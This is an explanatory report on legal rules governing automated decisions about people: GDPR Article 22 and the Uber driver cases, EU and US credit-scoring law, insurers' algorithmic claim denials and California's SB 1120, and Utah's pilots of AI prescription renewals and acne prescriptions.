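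Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. In 2020 the Austrian regulator had granted a request for information about how a decision was made, even though the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam reading is also circular, since drivers are entitled to this information only if the reviewer's role was a token one, but they need the information to prove that it was. The court eased the problem in practice by expecting Uber to produce the evidence.

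For decisions that qualify, the court required companies to disclose the factors behind the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber and its rival Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court answered that trade secrets might justify withholding some details but not refusing all disclosure.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied. It had given two of the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing about the automated part. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*, a statement from ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case.

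In the other two rulings of April 2023, on data requests to Uber and Ola, the court treated several routine processes as solely automated decisions, including Uber's pricing and Ola's fraud probability scores. It reasoned that each price matters little alone, but Uber sets one for every trip, and together they determine what a driver can earn. This extends Article 22 to decisions for which human review makes little sense, since nobody can consider each fare before a passenger accepts it. A platform that sets fares by software must therefore either rely on an exception to Article 22 or stop setting them that way.

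A Dutch foundation, WIE International, is now testing that point in a class action for drivers in seven countries. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied now earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. The foundation commissioned that estimate and drew the data from drivers' access requests, so the sample may over-represent drivers with a grievance. The court has not yet ruled on whether automation caused the losses.

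### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The European Commission wants to loosen the article through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on 19 November 2025. The package would turn the right in paragraph 1 into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would remain, but a company relying on a contract could automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

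This would remove the strongest objection to Uber's use of the contract exception, which is that employees could have checked the cases. PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. That is true of the prohibition, but the proposal would not excuse a company that failed to tell drivers about the automation or gave them no way to contest the decisions. It was still a proposal when the AP announced the fine, and it cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

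Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that solely automated decisions are now lawful by default unless they use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A platform would no longer need one of the three exceptions to deactivate a British driver by software alone.

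Britain has in effect moved from a ban with exceptions to human review on request, and a driver who has just lost their income must make that request. The test of meaningful involvement still matters, because even these lighter duties don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. But the act lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a looser reading could replace the ICO's strict one without a new act of Parliament. In 2023, James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, which supported the Amsterdam cases, complained that the British government planned to remove the protections the drivers had just won.

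The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account and, unlike Article 22, makes no exception for contract or consent. Member states had until December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a driver will need to check whether the country concerned has done so. Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive* gives the same deadline for the directive's better-known presumption that platform workers are employees. Platforms may still use token reviewers, but adding one is no longer enough to avoid the rule, because the platform has to show that the person took the decision.

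Enforcement has so far depended heavily on complaints. The fine against Uber required 171 drivers, a human rights organisation, an association that could extract their data, and about six years. Job applicants are in a weaker position because most never meet others rejected by the same software. Survey research that the AP published in April 2026 also found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action, in which national regulators examine the same subject in their own countries and compare results. The regulators will be able to ask employers for records that rejected applicants never see.

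## Credit scores: when a score counts as the decision

In consumer lending, a credit agency usually calculates a score and a bank buys it, then grants or refuses the loan. Uber, by contrast, used its own software both to rate drivers and to cut them off. The credit agency can say that it only sells information, and the bank can say that an employee signed the refusal. If both are right, neither has made a solely automated decision, even when the score determined the outcome.

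The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reasoning in 2023, and a new EU directive gives refused borrowers access to a person. American law lets lenders fully automate refusals but requires them to give specific reasons.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its contractual partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

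OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that it could.

The CJEU considered whether there was a decision, whether it was automated, and whether it significantly affected the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the court found the term broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision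 when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. The agency would also escape Article 22's other conditions, although its score had largely determined the outcome.

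The ruling makes token human review less useful to the industry. If a bank follows the score almost every time, having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal does not change the credit agency's legal position, because the agency has already produced the score.

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, because the CJEU confirmed the regulators' view that the article is a prohibition. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible exception, a section of Germany's data protection act that, among other things, forbids scores calculated from addresses alone. It doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if the section was incompatible with EU law.

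### Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not investigate the practice itself. Other claimants will need their own evidence of how banks use scores. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong.

Suppose two banks buy the same score from the same agency. Bank A refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants who score below 90, and Bank B refuses 600. The agency probably counts as having made a decision about Bank A's applicants but perhaps not about Bank B's, although it did the same work for both. Its legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

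Even Bank A's figure does not prove that the score determines the outcome, since its officers may read every bank statement and refuse people for the same missed payments that lowered their scores. An investigator could test this by comparing applicants just above and just below 90, who should be nearly identical in other respects. If the bank accepts 70% of those who score 90 or 91 and 5% of those who score 88 or 89, the score is determining the outcome. If the acceptance rate rises only gradually across the boundary, the officers are probably making their own judgments.

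A refused borrower cannot run this test because it requires data on thousands of other applicants, but a regulator can demand that data. The GDPR also requires companies to show that they process data lawfully, so a court could put the burden of proof on the credit agency, much as the Amsterdam court expected Uber to prove its human reviews. An agency could prepare by requiring banks to report approval rates for each score band.

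### What the agency must explain

In the next case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it relied on trade secrecy to withhold the rest. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

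The agency challenged the order, but an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, and the ruling became final. The agency supplied nothing more, yet Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, said it was satisfied. CK then went to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

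In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, even if the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

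The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. In CK's case, the agency might write that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such a statement is easy to understand, and an expert can check it by changing that input and running the model again. But a model with many inputs allows many such true statements, and the agency has an incentive to choose a harmless one. It would be more informative to tell CK that she would have passed if she were a man, since she could then complain of discrimination.

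The judges also ruled that if the real assessment differed from the contradictory score CK had seen, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real assessment.

If a credit agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that a country may not fix the result in advance, as Austria had done with a law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

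Agencies have a legitimate interest in keeping their formulas secret, since rivals could copy them and applicants could learn to game them. This procedure lets a judge inspect a formula without publishing it, but each dispute then needs a judge or an official with the time and expertise to examine a model. CK's case was back in Vienna more than five years after the first ruling in her favour.

### The right to a person in EU lending

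A borrower who relies on Article 22 of the GDPR may have to prove how strongly the bank drew on a score. The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), does not require that proof. It is enough that the bank's assessment involved automated processing.

Article 18 gives the borrower a right to human intervention, which has three parts. The borrower may obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, may give the lender their own view, and may request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the borrower without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also disclose that and inform the borrower of the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

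The bank owes this explanation even when an outside agency produced the score. It will need to get the relevant information from the agency, information the CJEU thought banks generally lacked. Banks can ask for it in their contracts, although a small lender may have little leverage over a dominant agency.

Article 18 also requires lenders to consider income, expenses and other economic circumstances in their assessment, and bars them from using health data or information from social networks. Lenders may not rely exclusively on credit history, so a bank that looks only at a score derived from past debts breaks the rule even if no one asks for a review.

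But the reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. A reviewer who learns that an applicant's missed payments date from an illness can revise the forecast. Article 18 doesn't specify how much time, training or authority the reviewer must have. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much. The directive leaves the GDPR in force, so a bank that refuses applications by software alone still needs an exception to the GDPR's Article 22. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the two laws have to be applied together, along with the EU's AI Act.

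These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, but only through national laws, and many governments were late. The European Commission sent formal notices, the first step in infringement proceedings, to 23 of the 27 member states because they had not reported putting the directive fully into national law, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Germany and Austria were among them. Both have since set rules that apply from 20 November, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* and KSV1870's *Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026* (2026). Elsewhere a borrower needs to check national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private bank.

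The new laws also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" schemes, which many shops approve in seconds. KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau, says businesses will have to do markedly more work. It has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells products that help with that work, but a half-hour review could easily cost more than the profit on a €60 purchase.

### American refusal letters

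In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to know the specific principal reasons, but not to have a person review the decision. The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and the right to dispute errors. The lender must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in its defence, but the CJEU rejected it. In the United States, the lender has the duty to explain the decision.

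This works only if the lender can tell which factors mattered. Suppose an American lender's model uses 200 inputs to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. The average estimate is 85%, the lender requires 87%, and one applicant gets 78%. The lender calculates how many percentage points each input added to or subtracted from the average, then compares the applicant with people who barely passed. The official interpretation of Regulation B accepts this kind of comparison.

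| Input | Applicant | People who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts in the past six months | −6 | −1 | 5 |
| Share of card limit in use | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Income | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| The other 196 inputs together | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Total | −7 | +2 | 9 |

An adequate letter would give "number of recent overdrafts" and "proportion of card limit in use" as the reasons. "Insufficient score" would be inadequate because it does not identify any factor. "Insufficient income" would be worse because it sounds specific and resembles an option on the standard form, even though the applicant's income raised the score. An applicant who believed it might look for a second job when they needed to stop overdrawing their account.

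With complex models, the calculation is less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose overdrafts lower the score only for people who have been in their job for less than a year. One method might attribute the whole effect to the overdrafts, while another would divide it between the overdrafts and the short time in the job. Both methods are defensible, but the reasons in the letter could depend on which one the lender uses. An inspector would therefore have to examine the lender's method as well as its letters.

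The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusals based on complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The 67 documents it withdrew also included a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The withdrawals removed the bureau's explanations of the law but left the statute and Regulation B in place. Neither exempts models that are hard to explain, but lenders now have less official help in applying the rule to them.

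### What bank supervisors expect of the model

A lender can give accurate reasons for the output of a bad model. American bank supervisors address model quality separately, through guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a new version, SR 26-2. It replaced most of SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, and concentrates on the models that matter most to a bank, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

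The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

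For those banks, it describes good practice. A bank normally validates a model before using it, by examining its design and data and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 90% of a group of borrowers would repay and only 80% did, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it. Validation continues while the model is in use. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have enough influence to get it changed. The same principles apply to models the bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

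The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and most of its advice protects the bank from bad predictions. It does not call for a person to look at each refusal. Outcomes analysis could also miss a model that wrongly rejects thousands of good customers, since the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It covers a conventional machine-learning score, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends refusing it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general risk management duties still apply to the excluded systems, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about them.

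The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, including its expected future capabilities. The framework covers credit decisions and advises examiners to look for more direct human oversight where a failure would do more harm. A bank may consider having a person approve each output before it takes effect, or having someone monitor the system who can intervene. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that this framework, too, creates no enforceable requirements.

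State attorneys general want Congress to control agentic AI more closely, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

Whatever supervisors decide, a lender must already give reasons when it uses a language model to refuse loans. The model can write a plausible refusal letter for any application, but Regulation B requires the stated reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered. If the lender cannot establish what led to the model's recommendation, even a reasonable-sounding letter may break the law.

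### A person or reasons?

Reasons are more useful when the data are wrong. If the applicant in the American example has never had an overdraft, the letter reveals that the lender has confused two customers or misread an account. A human reviewer with the same faulty file might confirm the refusal. Reasons can also help an applicant prepare for the next application, although an American lender need not say how many overdrafts would have been acceptable. The kind of statement the CJEU suggested in CK's case would include that information.

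A human reviewer is more useful when the data are right but incomplete, as when a borrower missed payments during an illness. In the EU, the borrower can tell the lender about the illness and request a new assessment. An American borrower can also tell the lender, but the US rule that lenders must give reasons does not require them to reconsider.

The two rights also depend on each other. A borrower who doesn't know that missed payments caused the refusal may spend the review talking about income. The directive therefore includes an explanation in the right to human intervention. But the borrower has to request the explanation, whereas an American lender often sends its reasons with the refusal.

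The staff time a lender spends on human review rises with the number of requests. A bank that refuses 30,000 applications a year and spends half an hour on each review would need 300 hours if 2% of those applicants asked for one, 3,000 hours if 20% did, and 15,000 hours if all did. A bank can reduce those hours by making the right to a review hard to find or the reviews superficial, so regulators would need to check how many people ask and how often the reviewer changes the result.

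Giving reasons costs little per letter once the software works. Most of the expense comes earlier, when the lender has to choose a model it can explain and test whether the explanations are accurate. If the most accurate model fails that test, the lender must either find a better way to explain it or use a simpler model and accept more bad loans or mistaken refusals.

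## Health care: insurance denials reserved to doctors and prescriptions issued without them

When a California health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, a clinician must make the decision, whether or not the patient asks. This is stricter than the European rule for refused loans, which requires a bank to offer a human review only if the borrower asks for it. Utah, by contrast, is reducing doctors' involvement by letting companies test software that prescribes medicine. Doctors approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample.

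### Refusals in bulk

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment a doctor has ordered if they judge it medically unnecessary. They may review it before it starts (prior authorisation), during a hospital stay or after the bill arrives. Insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

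In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these checks. A program called PxDx checked whether each billed test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

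Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said the program denied nobody care, because patients had already been treated. That is true, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. Policyholders sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed.

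nH Predict, the tool at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or at home. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to cut off payment against the advice of the patients' doctors.

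The complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90%, a figure journalists have often repeated. This is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. The figure therefore suggests that many denials were wrong, but it doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. But the health news site STAT reported that managers told staff in 2023 to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's forecast. An employee with that target has little freedom to disagree with the tool. A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though this doesn't show how much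 of the rise was due to nH Predict.

In February 2025 the Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and of good faith survived, partly because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether clinical staff and physicians had in fact made them.

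### What SB 1120 reserves to clinicians

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The California Medical Association sponsored it, citing news reports about automated denials (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024).

*California SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that a treatment is unnecessary, which makes refusing care on that ground a non-automatable decision in the terms used here. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

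Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) explain in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* that insurers may still use AI tools in reviews as long as a person decides whether care is medically necessary. A program could collect the records for a requested knee operation, compare them with clinical guidelines and flag that the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy. The tool must draw on the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about a group, which rules out a forecast based only on what happened to six million other people.

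The law covers any algorithm or software tool, so Cigna's argument that PxDx isn't AI would make no difference in California. But Cigna's doctors did sign the denials, and California already required a clinician to make such decisions before SB 1120, so the law's more demanding part is its list of what the clinician must consider. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, and a regulator could prove a breach only with records of how long each file was open or which documents the doctor looked at.

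Insurers also refuse claims for reasons other than medical necessity, such as an excluded treatment, lapsed cover or an incomplete form, and SB 1120 doesn't reserve those decisions to a clinician. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace gave medical necessity as the reason for only about 6% of their in-network denials in 2023. California runs its own marketplace, so its share may differ. Denials for medical necessity probably include many of the most serious ones, but an insurer could still automate most of its refusals without breaking the law.

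### Enforcement, and the patients it misses

Two state agencies enforce SB 1120: the Department of Managed Health Care for health plans and the Department of Insurance for insurers. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1120* (2024). The law also imposes disclosure and audit requirements, as Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes, so an inspector can ask for the tool as well as the files. Separately, a Californian whose plan refuses treatment can ask the state for a review by independent doctors.

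Federal law largely shields plans that employers fund themselves from state law, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped the patients in the nH Predict case even if they had lived in California. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a denial before issuing it.

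Other states have passed similar laws. By the end of July 2026, governors in 22 states had signed 33 laws on AI in health care that year, according to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, though many of those concern other uses. The laws on insurance differ in how much they leave to the machine:

| State | In force from | Rule on denials |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a competent clinician may find care medically unnecessary |
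| Texas | September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity |
| Arizona | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director must review each such denial individually and use independent judgement |

Nebraska's word "sole" creates the same problem as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an insurer can get around it by adding a doctor who always agrees with the algorithm. Arizona's rule is harder to satisfy with a token reviewer, at least as written.

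### WISeR: a clinician whose employer gains from refusal

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly paid for treatment without prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year experiment called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

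Technology companies review the requests with AI and other tools. The software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must confirm any finding that Medicare shouldn't pay. CMS gives each company a share of the money its reviews save, adjusted for its performance on quality measures.

If the vendor's share is 15% and a nerve stimulator costs $20,000, the vendor could earn $3,000 if the operation doesn't go ahead and nothing if it does. The clinician who must confirm the refusal works for the vendor. CMS has tried to limit this conflict of interest by auditing the vendors and letting doctors resubmit a request as often as they like, and patients keep their right to appeal. Those measures help patients whose doctors persist, but other patients still depend on the judgment of the vendor's clinician.

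### Should a machine be allowed to say yes?

The rules in Texas and WISeR let software approve a treatment but not refuse one. California's position is less certain. SB 1120's list of things software may not do includes denying, delaying and modifying care, but not approving it. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, nevertheless read the law as requiring a clinician to make every determination of medical necessity, including those that lead to approval. The text gives this reading some support, because it reserves these determinations to clinicians and makes no exception for favourable ones. But the reading would make patients wait for a doctor to confirm something that nobody disputes, which seems odd for a law meant to protect them.

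The best argument for treating approvals and denials differently is that a doctor has already requested the treatment. If software approves the request, the patient gets what a clinician who examined them recommended, whereas a denial overrides that clinician. Insurers also have their own reason to look for wrongful approvals, since they pay for them.

Reserving denials for clinicians still leaves the software's mistaken approvals unchecked. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, and 1,500 of them are for treatment that won't help the patient. The software approves 8,300 immediately and sends 1,700 to clinicians, including 800 for treatment the patient needs. Careful clinicians can approve all 800. But the software has also approved 600 useless treatments, which no clinician at the insurer will review. Some of those patients will have an operation with risks and no benefit, and other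 policyholders will share the cost.

A rule on denials may even increase that number. If it costs $60 for a doctor to review a request for a $50 test, the insurer saves money by approving every such test. That is usually harmless, but the insurer's interest in saving money gives patients little protection against treatments that are cheap and dangerous, as many prescription drugs are.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

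Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test a product. The agency that regulates the activity must agree. Each test lasts up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first medical test involves Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list initially had 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no controlled substances. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI verifies the existing prescription, checks for interactions with other drugs, and asks about side effects, allergies and whether the medicine is still working. It can recommend renewal or pass the case to a doctor.

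The software may therefore approve a renewal but must leave any possible refusal to a person, much as under the insurance laws. Here, though, approval is the risky decision, because the original doctor's recommendation may be months old and a renewal is partly meant to check whether it still holds.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out the state's plan to withdraw doctors' sign-off in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check a random sample. Tanner reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase in November 2026, about a year after its agreement began.

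Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. In January 2026, a state spokesperson had cited company data showing that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

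The method behind the 97% figure favored the software. For every 1,000 renewals the software recommended, the first doctor accepted 910 and questioned 90. A second doctor reviewed only those 90, which reduced the number questioned to about 30. The second review could only raise the figure, because the 910 accepted renewals, some of which a second doctor might have questioned, were never reviewed again. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

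Utah officials said in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fairer comparison because it allows for ordinary disagreement between doctors, but it can't reveal a mistake that the AI and the doctors share, such as missing a problem that only a blood test would show.

When the AI declined to recommend renewal, doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the cases they reviewed. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients a wait, but unless the software also got better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, it would approve more renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

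The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only reports that patients liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

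### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and they had learned of the project only after it was running. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it didn't address the later phases, which were the board's main concern. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

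A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that Doctronic's AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug that lowers it. A doctor who renews lisinopril without seeing the patient can't either, so part of this objection applies to remote prescribing in general. Doctronic's patients must see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

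Utah has changed the terms as problems emerged. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. Both had passed the original vetting. The state also now requires 250 renewals within each group of drugs before Doctronic can leave the first phase, rather than 250 in total.

### New prescriptions for acne

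Nolla Health announced a more ambitious pilot on 5 October 2026, in which its software diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Patients in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month.

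The software can prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, as well as people with severe acne. Isotretinoin, an effective acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, is forbidden. Sign-off again disappears in stages:

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before it takes effect |
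| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. If a serious event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having doctors approve every prescription.

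### How much 100 good prescriptions prove

If doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions and the cases are independent, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the software's error rate is no higher than about 3%. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 cases, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the upper limit.

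| Cases with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An error rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. Many of those errors would cause only irritation or a wasted month if the drug were an acne cream, but the same rate would be alarming for a heart drug. Regulators should require more cases when errors do more harm, which is a reason to start with acne.

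Utah was right to change Doctronic's test. With 250 renewals spread over 191 drugs, the AI might have renewed a particular drug only once or twice before doctors stopped approving each renewal. Even ten correct renewals of that drug would be compatible with an error rate of 26%, as the first row of the table shows. The same arithmetic applies to any group of patients that is rare among the first 100.

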